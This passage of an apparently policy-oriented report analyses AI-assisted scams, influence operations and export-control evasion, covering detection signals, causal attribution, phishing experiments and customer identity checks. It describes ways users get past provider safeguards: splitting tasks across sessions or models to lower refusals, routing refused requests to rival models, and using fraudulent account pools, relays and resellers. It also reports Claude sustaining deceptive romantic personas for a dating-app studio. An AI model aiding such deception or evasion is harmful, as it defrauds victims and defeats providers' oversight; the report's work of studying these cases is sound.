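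A probability of 0.2% is a good reason not to close an account, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because the provider can take smaller steps, such as asking the customer for the app's name and reading its advertising. If the app turns out to be a well-known AI companion, the provider has lost a few minutes. However, making 200,000 such enquiries would take a lot of work.

The initial probability that an account is criminal matters as much as the signals do. If 1 account in 100 were criminal, as might be true of those from an unauthorised reseller, a single signal with the same likelihood ratio would raise the probability to about 17%. A seller that advertises its bot for romance scams starts with a far higher probability than that, and learns almost nothing from one more flirtatious message.

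The text of a scam in a conversation can be weak evidence that the user is a scammer. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers used it for scams. Many of these people presumably paste in the message they received, so a filter that flagged every conversation containing the text of a scam could flag more intended victims than scammers.

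An account can also mislead a provider when nothing in it is false. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of probable freelancers in Russia who were writing software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work. A reviewer who examined one of those eight would have correctly found nothing wrong with it, but would have been mistaken to conclude that the customer was harmless.

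### When the signals are connected

Multiplying the three ratios is correct only if the signals are independent within each group. Among criminals, an account that shows one signal must be no more likely than others to show the next, and the same must be true among honest customers. Real signals are often connected. Romantic language, long late-night chats and an instruction to stay in character all occur together in an honest companion app, so a provider that has seen the first learns little from the other two.

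To allow for this, the provider has to calculate the second ratio only among accounts that already show the first signal, and the third only among accounts that show both. If those ratios are 3 and 2 instead of 20 each, the combined ratio is 20 × 3 × 2 = 120, and the probability is about 1.2% instead of the 44% from the simple calculation. If the three signals always occur together, the second and third add nothing and the probability stays at 0.2%. A company that treats connected signals as independent will overestimate the strength of its evidence and accuse many honest customers.

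A connection between two facts can also make them stronger evidence than simple multiplication suggests. Honest companion apps run AI personas, and honest dating apps promise real members, so either fact alone is almost no evidence of dishonesty. But hardly any honest business does both at once, and the Chinese studio did both on every one of its apps, so the two facts together are close to conclusive. Anthropic had the personas, and anyone who knew which app to look up could have read the promise in its advertising.

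This makes it risky to judge in advance which facts are worth passing on. A company that shared only its most suspicious findings would not mention that a customer runs a dating service.

### Buying parts for a Russian design bureau

The problem also arises outside scams. Anthropic describes a case, GTG-27006, in which a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to research and buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. He was looking for German magnetometers (which measure magnetic fields), several thousand space-grade solar wafers, oxygen systems for aircrew, and information technology and encryption systems. He had also secured a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

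Much of this was office work. Claude looked up suppliers, drafted requests for quotes in three languages and wrote tender specifications. It used browser automation to collect prices for roughly 40 items per tender, and it merged the spreadsheets. Anthropic says this kind of procurement is particularly hard to identify because the requests seem "individually mundane".

The other companies would have seen even less. The emails presented the buyer as someone in foreign outreach at an unnamed research organisation, and the manager claimed the magnetometers were for civilian biomedical work. If the sale went through a Chinese distributor as planned, the German manufacturer might have seen only an order from China. The distributor had a better clue because the emails asked for delivery to Russia.

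"Individually mundane" fairly describes the quotes, tenders and supplier searches, but not everything in Anthropic's own account. The manager also had Claude write briefings for his director that openly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls and acknowledged that direct supply was blocked. Someone reading one of those briefings could have recognized the scheme without piecing together weak signals. A lawyer or journalist might also describe such a scheme, but would be unlikely to ask for quotes on the goods at the same time.

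However, some of the mundane requests may have been as harmless as they looked. Anthropic could not confirm that every order was ultimately for a government or defence customer. If a provider had banned the manager for his briefings, it would probably also have stopped some lawful purchasing. That seems acceptable here, but it might not be if the only evidence were a Russian delivery address.

### Dividing a job between models

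An organiser can also split a job among several AI companies, or across many separate conversations with one model. OpenAI describes a covert influence campaign, "Stop News", that appeared to be the work of a Russian marketing company. Its operators had ChatGPT write a video script, then cut it into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to turn each into a prompt, apparently for another company's video generator. One of the finished videos praised Russia's "Africa Corps". Whoever ran the generator would have received descriptions of short scenes without the argument that connected them.

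Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe by itself. Later measurements suggest that the problem persists with newer models. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that harm spread across innocent-looking queries is hard to detect by checking one query at a time. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, found that nine more recent models refused less on average when the same work was split across separate sessions, although some showed no such weakness. In a real case, Anthropic observed in 2026 that its safeguards performed less consistently when a malicious user fragmented his work.

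These findings are about tasks that a model would tend to refuse if it saw the whole task. The dating studio doesn't seem to have faced such refusals, since Claude stayed in character in almost every sampled exchange. It more likely used several models for the same reasons any developer would. A small model is good enough for short suggested replies, and pictures need an image model. Using several companies' models is therefore poor evidence of bad intent, but it still means each company sees only part of the operation, whether or not the customer intended that.

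### How innocent was each step?

A company that says its contribution was harmless may mean that nothing was wrong with the work, or only that it didn't notice what was wrong. The individual jobs in these cases fall into three groups.

Some steps were harmless in themselves, such as editing a portrait or looking up a supplier of solar wafers. Checking users' photos for forbidden content even protects people when it is done for a legitimate app. A company doing such work could examine every detail of the request and find no reason to refuse it. Its claim of innocence is strong as long as nobody has told it who the customer is.

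Other jobs become suspicious only in volume. People often follow each other back on social media to be friendly, but someone who pays workers for each follow is running a business. A novelist could need one romantic character, but not 4,700. Volume has to be judged against what is normal for that kind of customer. The studio's 2.36 million messages would not stand out beside the traffic of a large companion app such as Talkie, which would pass that total if fewer than a quarter of its monthly users received one message each. The same total would look odd coming from customers with no known product, and a large group of throwaway organisations is roughly that. A supplier that bills by use already has the figures to make this comparison, so it has less excuse for missing a suspicious volume than for misreading a single message.

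The last group is plainly deceptive. It includes the invented visitors, the recordings passed off as live video, the disguise for app reviewers and the Moscow manager's briefings. Programmers often fill an unfinished app with made-up likes to test it, so a few lines of code that create them are weak evidence of deception. But testing doesn't require a list of paying users who have started to suspect a bot, and the studio clearly knew what that list was for. If Claude helped to build it, Anthropic had evidence of deception on its servers, but that doesn't mean anyone there had read it. The section on liability discusses how far the law treats storing evidence as the same as having read it.

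How an organiser packages a job can move it from one group to another. A scam network that OpenAI banned in 2025 ran WhatsApp investment chats in which half a dozen accounts discussed their trades in front of a single target. The scammers wrote every part themselves and had ChatGPT translate the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. Any one line would have looked like small talk about money. The block contained all sides of a discussion among supposed strangers, which is much stronger evidence of a scam, though a member of a real group chat might also paste in a whole conversation for translation.

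A warning can also change whether a company can reasonably call its work harmless. After banning the studio's accounts, Anthropic passed its findings to the other AI companies whose models the studio had used, and gave Apple and Google details of the disguised apps. Before that, the image company had no particular reason to question an order for another avatar. If the studio placed the same order again and the company recognised it, the company could no longer reasonably call the work harmless.

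## How much of the harm did the AI model cause?

Measuring an AI model's contribution to harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Much of the disagreement about how much harm AI does comes from different ideas of what "otherwise" should include.

### The but-for test

The usual starting point in law and everyday life is the but-for test, under which a contribution caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. When the harm is financial, the test can also give an amount, which is the actual loss minus the loss that would have occurred without the contribution.

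A hypothetical scam needs fake accounts to reach its targets and a payment channel to collect their money. It takes $60,000 a month when the scammers write their own messages and $100,000 when an AI model writes them. If either the accounts or the payment channel is missing, it takes nothing. The but-for share is therefore $100,000 for the accounts seller, $100,000 for the payment company and $40,000 for the model provider. These shares add up to $240,000, although the victims lost only $100,000.

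Each figure is correct on its own. Removing the accounts alone would save the victims $100,000. But removing both the accounts and the payment channel would save them the same $100,000, not $200,000, so adding the figures or treating them as shares of a total makes no sense.

When a substitute is available, the but-for test errs in the other direction and understates each provider's share. Suppose the scammers subscribe to two equally good models, and either one is enough to raise their takings to $100,000. If either provider closes their account, they can rely on the other and lose nothing. Each provider's but-for share is therefore zero, yet having a model earned the scammers an extra $40,000. CloudSeven's customers were in roughly this position because they had several models to choose from.

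### Causes that were not strictly necessary

Lawyers know this problem from the textbook case of two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. Neither fire was necessary, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither burned the house down. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a solution in *Causation in the Law* (1959), which Richard Wright developed in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under Wright's NESS test (short for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result.

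Even without the second fire, the set of conditions made up of the first fire, the dry timber and the air was enough to burn the house down. The timber and air alone were not enough, so the first fire is a cause. The second fire is also a cause by the same reasoning. Likewise, if both models wrote messages for the scam and either could have done all of the work, both providers contributed to the loss.

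A model that the scammers could have used but didn't is not one of the actual conditions, so its existence can't stop the model they did use from being a cause.

However, a great many things count as causes under the NESS test, including the electricity company's supply of power. Hart and Honoré dealt with this partly by separating causes from background conditions and giving special weight to free, deliberate human acts, such as a scammer's decision to defraud someone. (Courts draw similar distinctions, which the section on liability covers.) The test also can't establish how much the accounts seller and the model provider each contributed, only that both did.

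### Dividing up the total

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Each supplier's share is the average amount by which the scam's takings rise when that supplier joins, calculated over every order in which the suppliers could join one at a time. Shapley proved that this is the only method that meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, and a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing.

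In the invented scam there are six possible orders. The amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Order of joining | Accounts add | Payments add | Model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts, payments, model | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Accounts, model, payments | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Payments, accounts, model | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Payments, model, accounts | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, accounts, payments | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Model, payments, accounts | 100 | 0 | 0 |
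| **Average** | **43.3** | **43.3** | **13.3** |

The shares now add up to $100,000, apart from rounding. The model provider's share is $13,300, a third of its but-for figure, because the model adds $40,000 only in the two orders where it comes last.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that without this provider the scammers would have used another company's model and taken $90,000. The provider then adds only $10,000 when it joins last, and its share falls to $3,300, even though its own conduct is the same.

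The share also depends on how many other participants the scam needs. The example left out the campaign organiser, whom the scam also needs. If the organiser is included and the baseline stays at the original $60,000, the model's share falls from $13,300 to $10,000 and the other three get $30,000 each. If the scam also needs a separate hosting company, the model's share falls to $8,000. An organiser who splits the same work among more indispensable sellers makes the provider's share look smaller.

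In the version with the organiser, the person who planned the fraud gets the same share as the seller of the accounts, who may have believed that the buyer was a marketing agency. A trafficked worker would also get that share if the scam could not run without them. The calculation measures contribution rather than blame, because it uses only the money that each combination of contributors brings in and leaves out what anyone knew, intended or could have refused to do.

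The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of assigning blame in such cases "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. He thought each official should answer for what he or she personally did, taking account of excuses such as ignorance and compulsion, rather than all the blame falling on the person at the top or being spread over the whole organisation.

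A more basic problem in real cases is that the calculation needs the takings for every combination of suppliers, but a real scam has takings only for the combination its organiser used. For Date Bait, even that figure is an unverified estimate. Anyone doing the calculation would also have to work out what a replacement for the missing supplier would have achieved.

### Would another model have done the job?

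A provider accused of helping a scam can reply that the scammers would have used another model. This reply is most plausible for open-weight models, where the provider has no account to close.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how good these substitutes are. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

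Other estimates are somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

Even a ten-month gap may hardly matter for a romance scam. Mozilla considers either kind of model good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and writing a flirtatious reply takes a minute or two. The gap matters more when the work is difficult. Anthropic describes a researcher who planned bird flu experiments using only its weakest class of models, because its safety filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. The company estimated that the researcher got mostly clerical help, and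 much less than a stronger model would have given.

Some users arrange a substitute model in advance. A platform for life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

The best-documented example of a campaign continuing after a model refused to help is the Chinese influence operation whose operators called their work "cyber special operations". In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report broadly followed the earlier draft and had five main themes, including immigration, living costs and American tariffs.

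The campaign seems to have gone ahead despite the refusal, but it doesn't seem to have achieved much. OpenAI found a YouTube channel whose most popular video on the subject had four views by late November, and tweets that mostly had no engagement. In another update, the user's unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts had received more than 300 shares or comments. It is impossible to know whether ChatGPT's advice would have helped, but with a success rate below 0.3%, a better plan might not have made much difference.

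Scammers go to some trouble to use ChatGPT, which suggests that other models are not perfect substitutes for it. From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders of scam compounds about AI. All 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 mentioned instructions to reach it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Managers told staff to avoid Chinese models because they feared government surveillance. However, a model downloaded and run on a compound's own computers sends nothing to its developer, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since those interviews.

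The insiders also said that using trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying for API access. The substitute for a fully automated chatbot may therefore be a person typing under threat of violence. If so, banning the chatbot could leave the victims' losses unchanged and harm the people forced to replace it.

Even where the substitute is excellent, the argument is a poor excuse. A getaway driver is still guilty if the robbers could have used another driver. If the excuse worked for one provider, it would work for all of them, and nobody would be responsible for the extra $40,000 in the example of the two subscriptions. Thompson rejected the same excuse from officials who said somebody else would have done the job if they had refused. The substitutes also exist partly because other companies are willing to supply them. If every provider refused, there would be fewer substitutes, although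 nobody can recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Replaceability matters much more for predicting what a ban will achieve than for assigning responsibility. A provider can be right that closing an account would save very little money and still be responsible for serving a customer it had good reason to suspect.

### The same text on different accounts

OpenAI gave the name "Fish Food" to a content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. A user once had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI's investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

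OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets. The numbers largely support this, since the larger account had over 700 times as many followers and its tweet had about 2,600 times as many views. The remaining factor of three or four could come from the wording, the timing or luck.

However, the same model wrote all six tweets, so we can't tell from the comparison how tweets by a human writer would have done. Even if ChatGPT added nothing to their reach, it may have saved Rybar the cost of a writer fluent in English.

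The user behind "No Bell", another operation in the same report, was probably in Russia and generated posts and articles about African politics. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none, but several African news websites published its articles under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", a scholar who does not appear to exist. OpenAI rated No Bell slightly above Fish Food on a six-point scale of how far influence campaigns spread, because mainstream news sites had carried the articles. Both operations relied on somebody else's audience, which is much harder to replace than the generated text.

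### Experiments on scam success

Controlled experiments can directly compare AI with a chosen alternative. The largest body of work is on phishing, in which a sender uses an email to trick the recipient into clicking a harmful link, and especially on spear phishing, in which the sender tailors the email to the recipient.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that divided 101 volunteers, who were students or others affiliated with universities, into four groups. One group received a spam email that the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it, and 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by an AI system that researched each person online and wrote without human help, and 56% for AI emails with some human editing.

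AI raised the click rate by 42 percentage points compared with ordinary spam, but did not raise it compared with messages written by an expert. Both are but-for comparisons, and choosing between them requires knowing which the scammer would have used without AI.

The model's main advantage was its low cost. The study's earlier version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), found that a person took about 34 minutes to research one target and write the email, while the AI did it for roughly four cents. The researchers estimated the profit by assuming that a successful fraud earns $136, that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, and that the scammer could otherwise earn an average Russian wage. On those assumptions, an expert writing by hand would lose about $2 an hour, and the automated system would make about $95 an hour.

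These profit estimates are rough. The $136 is an industry estimate, the 2.35% comes from legitimate marketing, and the calculation leaves out the work of turning a click into money. Building the system also cost an estimated $16,120 in an engineer's time, so a scammer would need about 10,000 targets to break even. The break-even point is probably much lower now that AI can write most of the software.

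AI did less well in a much larger field experiment. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to 7,741 people as part of a university's security training. Generic emails had a click rate of 3.9%, with little difference between those written by a person and those written by a model. The rate was 10.0% for emails personalised by AI and 24.2% for emails personalised by people.

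The two studies reached different results on how AI compares with human writers, partly because the humans had different tasks. Heiding and colleagues' experts wrote one email for a group of 25, while the writers in Czybik and colleagues' study tailored each email to its recipient. Czybik and colleagues also used only open-weight models on their own machines and did not try hard to optimise them, so they regard their result as a lower limit. This is useful evidence for the substitute argument, because a scammer with no account at any AI company could more than double the click rate of generic phishing for about $0.03 an email.

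Even the weaker AI emails would get more clicks in total, because far more of them can be produced. A person who spends 34 minutes on each personalised email can write about 14 in an eight-hour day, which would bring in three or four clicks at a click rate of 24.2%. Thirty dollars would buy 1,000 of the AI emails, which would bring in about 100 clicks. This comparison combines figures from two studies, so it is only a rough guide, but the difference is large.

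Romance scams need weeks of conversation. Gressel and colleagues came closer to that by having 22 people chat on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners they believed were human. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants and the human persuaded 18%. Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

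The study was so small that the difference is only about ten participants against four. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app. The researchers point out that real scammers have months of practice, and scammers may also use video calls, which the study banned. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending $5,000. The result is good evidence that AI can win a stranger's trust, but weak evidence about how much more money scammers would make by using it.

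The insiders described a more modest use of AI than this experiment tested. Staff pasted text into ChatGPT to translate it, improve its tone or draft the next reply. Fewer than 35% of the insiders mentioned pilots in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once, and none reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The right comparison for most compounds at the time was therefore between a worker using ChatGPT and the same worker using ordinary translation software, but none of these experiments made that comparison.

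### Anthropic's measure of uplift

AI companies can't run experiments on real crimes, so they estimate their models' effect from what they see in accounts. Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. It gives no formula for these, but its cases suggest what it means. Its report describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms. One intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. One member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for passwords and access keys. Another broke into a software company and used that access to take data from around 200 of its customers.

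Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean both a boost in capability and additional harm, which can differ a lot. A group in Yemen gained a large boost in capability by using Claude Code in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for a rocket. But the only test flight that Anthropic knows of apparently failed, so the rocket may not have harmed anyone yet. For the dating apps, the number of messages is known but not the financial loss.

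The definition also compares using AI with using no AI, not with using another company's model, so it leaves out the substitute argument. In the invented scam, uplift would be $40,000 even if a rival model could have produced most of it. That figure is right for judging how much AI in general adds to crime, but too high for judging what would change if one company alone refused to help.

Speed, scale and depth describe what the attacker does. Someone who sends ten times as many messages does not necessarily do ten times as much damage, particularly if the extra messages go to people less likely to respond. These measures also leave out other suppliers' contributions, most of which the AI company can't see. Anthropic says it selected its published cases because they were notable or novel, so their average uplift would not describe typical misuse.

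### Why national losses are not AI losses

Public debate often relies on much larger numbers. *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee for the Consumer Federation of America, cites the losses Americans reported to the FBI. Winters acknowledges that AI is not the only cause of scams, but says losses have "absolutely exploded" since generative AI became commercially available, which he dates to the end of 2023.

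| Year | Reported losses | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 40% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 35% |
| 2025 | $20.87 billion | 29% |

In percentage terms, losses were rising faster before that date than after it. If they had kept growing at the 2021–2023 rate, they would have reached about $22.6 billion in 2025, $1.7 billion more than they actually did. In dollars, however, the increase since 2023 is the largest in the table, so the same data can be used to suggest that AI sped up the growth in losses or slowed it. Nobody knows how losses would have grown without AI, so blaming it for the whole increase since 2023 is as unreasonable as concluding that it saved Americans $1.7 billion.

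The totals also depend on how many victims report their losses. Winters puts the true cost at between 7 and 25 times the reported amount, which for 2025 would be about $146 billion to $522 billion. If the share of losses that people report rose from one-fourteenth to one-seventh, the official total would double with no additional scams.

Counting how often scammers use AI doesn't show how much of the harm AI caused. Winters cites a Columbia University finding that AI now generates half of all spam emails. If those emails resemble the generic ones in Czybik and colleagues' experiment, people would have clicked on human-written versions about as often. AI could then have caused far less than half of the losses from spam, mainly by making it cheaper to send more.

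AI also prevents some losses. In the 2024 phishing study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms, though only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate. A full estimate of AI's effect would subtract the losses people avoided because a model warned them, but people don't report avoided losses to the FBI.

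## What do identity checks on customers stop?

Closing a scammer's account achieves little if the scammer can quickly open another. Identity checks make that harder, and thorough ones may also reveal what a harmless-looking order is for. Banks have the longest experience with such checks, which they call "know your customer" (KYC).

### From banks to AI companies

Criminals prefer bank accounts that can't be traced to them, so governments require banks to find out whose money they hold. In the United States, these "know your customer" (KYC) duties grew out of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Jackson Wood of Descartes, which sells compliance software, divides KYC into three parts. The bank collects the customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, looks at what the customer does and where the money comes from, and assesses the risk of money laundering, terrorist financing,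 fraud and theft.

Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed the same duty for companies that supply the computing power for AI. Egan and Heim were concerned about the development of very capable models and loopholes in export controls. A romance scam needs far less computing power than developing such models, so a check aimed at scammers would have to come from the company that serves the model they use.

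KYC can mean any of five checks for that company. The table applies them to the Chinese studio behind the dating apps. The last column is hypothetical because the studio relied on resellers and throwaway organisations.

| Check | Question | What an effective check might have found |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identity | Is this person who they claim to be? | The name of an employee |
| Organisation | Does the company exist, and does this person act for it? | An app studio in China, where Anthropic offers no service |
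| Purpose | What is the model for? | "A companion app" or "a dating app" |
| Beneficiary | Who is behind the customer? | The studio, in cases where a reseller held the account |
| Monitoring | Does the use still fit the stated purpose? | Thousands of romantic personas |

Checking the organisation alone would have turned the studio away, but only because of its location. A studio in Texas with the same business would have passed. For that studio, the useful question is what it wants the model for. Its thousands of invented characters would contradict the answer "a dating app", and its advertising would contradict "a companion app". Even a false answer gives the provider a claim to check, which helps if someone takes the time to check it.

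The company that edited the portraits was in a harder position, because the studio could have truthfully said that the pictures were avatars for a dating app, which would have sounded fine. The name of the app or the studio would have been more useful than the purpose, because suppliers that each held one weak signal could easily use a verified company name to tell that they had the same customer. Matching customers by name fails if the studio registers under a different name with each supplier. It also requires competitors to tell each other who their customers are, which honest customers may reasonably dislike.

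Identifying the beneficiary matters most when the customer is a front. Anthropic reports that MiniMax, the owner of the companion app Talkie, set up a reseller of American models through a shell company with no obvious links to it. A shell company can have genuine registration papers, so a check on the organisation would confirm that the company exists but might not reveal MiniMax's involvement.

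### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), developers had to show a government identity document from a country where OpenAI offers its API to use the most advanced models. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limits how many organisations one person can verify, but a campaign organiser could recruit other people to verify more.

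The process has since expanded, and on paper OpenAI can now check the person, the organisation and the purpose. OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification* explains that some products and models require a check on the business, a check on a person, or both. A business should be ready to give its legal name, address and, if asked, a tax number. OpenAI also asks about the organisation's activities or intended use, and may compare the answers with official registers and screen the customer for risk. The personal check requires a physical identity document and sometimes a selfie.

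Anthropic announced its own checks in April 2026. The user photographs an identity document and takes a live selfie, and an outside company, Persona, compares them. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that users may be asked to verify their identity when they use certain capabilities, or as part of what Anthropic calls "routine platform integrity checks". By September, signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from China, Russia or Iran, could also trigger a check. Anthropic bans accounts that then fail it.

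Identity checks required only for the most advanced models would miss much of the fraud described so far. The chat agent that earned more trust than a human in Gressel and colleagues' experiment ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both long out of date. Anthropic's checks can apply to an account on any model, but only after suspicious activity. By then the scammer may have been using the account for weeks.

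Trusted-access programmes go further, reserving certain capabilities for customers the provider has vetted. Anthropic argues that this is the only safe way to offer frontier capabilities in biology, because a filter can't reliably tell what an expert intends to do with dual-use research. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) makes a similar argument for AI tools that design proteins, and proposes replacing filters that inspect the content of requests with three tiers of customer checks modelled on anti-money-laundering rules.

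The same reasoning applies to fraud, since the same message can be written to a lover or to a victim, but the same solution doesn't work. A company can vet everyone who needs help with dangerous viruses because few people do. Almost anyone may want a translation or a friendly message, so a provider can't reserve those for approved customers without closing its service to the public.

The US government briefly imposed a much stricter kind of trusted access in June 2026. It required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's most advanced models, and authorised their release to specific partners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement of this kind unprecedented. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the requirement.

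Restricting access also gives criminals a reason to attack whoever has it. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model and, in about four days, attacked roughly thirty AI companies. The group never reached the model, but it stole other working credentials.

### The American cloud rule

No general American law appears to require a model provider to identify its customers. The closest attempt is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in January 2024. It would require companies that rent out servers and similar infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It would also cover the training of large AI models that could be useful in cyberattacks.

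The rule still seems to be only a proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post by a seller of identity checks, still described the final version as pending in 2026. The president renewed the underlying emergency in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The renewal keeps the legal basis in place but doesn't bring the rule into force.

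Even if the government adopts the rule, it may not cover chatbots. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the rule's definition was vague enough to include almost any online service into which users type information. Someone who wanted the rule to cover model providers might see that vagueness as an advantage.

A different rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a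 company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

That is a beneficiary check, because it covers the customer's owner. But the threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A scam office that pays for API access would fall far below it.

The bills before Congress in 2026 mostly address other problems. The BLADE Act would name and sanction foreign organisations that copy American models, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). The GUARD Act would make people prove their age before using a chatbot, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?*. That check would at best establish that a scammer is an adult. A more relevant pending bill, listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), would require identity checks on advertisers. In Date Bait, checking who bought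 the targeted advertisements might have done more good than checking who used ChatGPT.

### Resellers and relays

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains the best evidence of how large customers avoid the existing controls. Much of it concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic says operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned the pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one.

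Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period. If Moonshot spread those requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, no more than an ordinary user might. After earlier bans of this kind, new accounts replaced the old ones within hours, according to Just Security.

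In one of the report's biology cases, an account used to draft a grant application on poxviruses turned out to be a relay, which forwards requests from other people. It served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour on the grant application. If the account holder had shown a passport, Anthropic would have learned who ran the relay but not who was working on poxviruses.

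The platform for life scientists that sent refused requests to a competitor's model was also hard to shut out. Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Within weeks he was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The scientists kept reaching Claude through partner services that don't keep the content of requests, which made monitoring difficult.

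These numbers are a poor guide to how many accounts fraudsters hold. An AI laboratory that wants to copy a model needs millions of exchanges and can afford thousands of accounts, while a small scam office may need only a handful. But fraudsters can use the same methods, because different customers share the same infrastructure. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from its competitors DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The dating studio relied on the same kind of Chinese resellers to get access and switch accounts. A scammer who can rent part of a pool of accounts that somebody built for another purpose doesn't have to know how to create 5,000 false ones.

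This sharing can also work against the scammer. Anthropic says it often shuts down accounts in these networks through its general measures against account abuse. It can therefore cut off a scammer without having recognised the scam, but it may also cut off people who only wanted a discount.

*Free tokens for sale*, a study by Okta, which sells login and sign-up controls, found resellers of AI access who charged 70% to 90% less than the official subscription price. One had 881 registered users, according to a page its operators had left exposed. The reseller claimed to charge 5% to 15% of the official price for each unit of text, by pooling accounts with free credit from Amazon's cloud service. Amazon also sells access to Claude, so Anthropic may never have applied its own identity check.

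### Stolen credentials

A sign-up check also fails when a criminal takes over someone else's account. Software that uses an AI model through an API identifies itself with a key, a string of characters that it sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can send requests that appear to come from the customer who passed the check.

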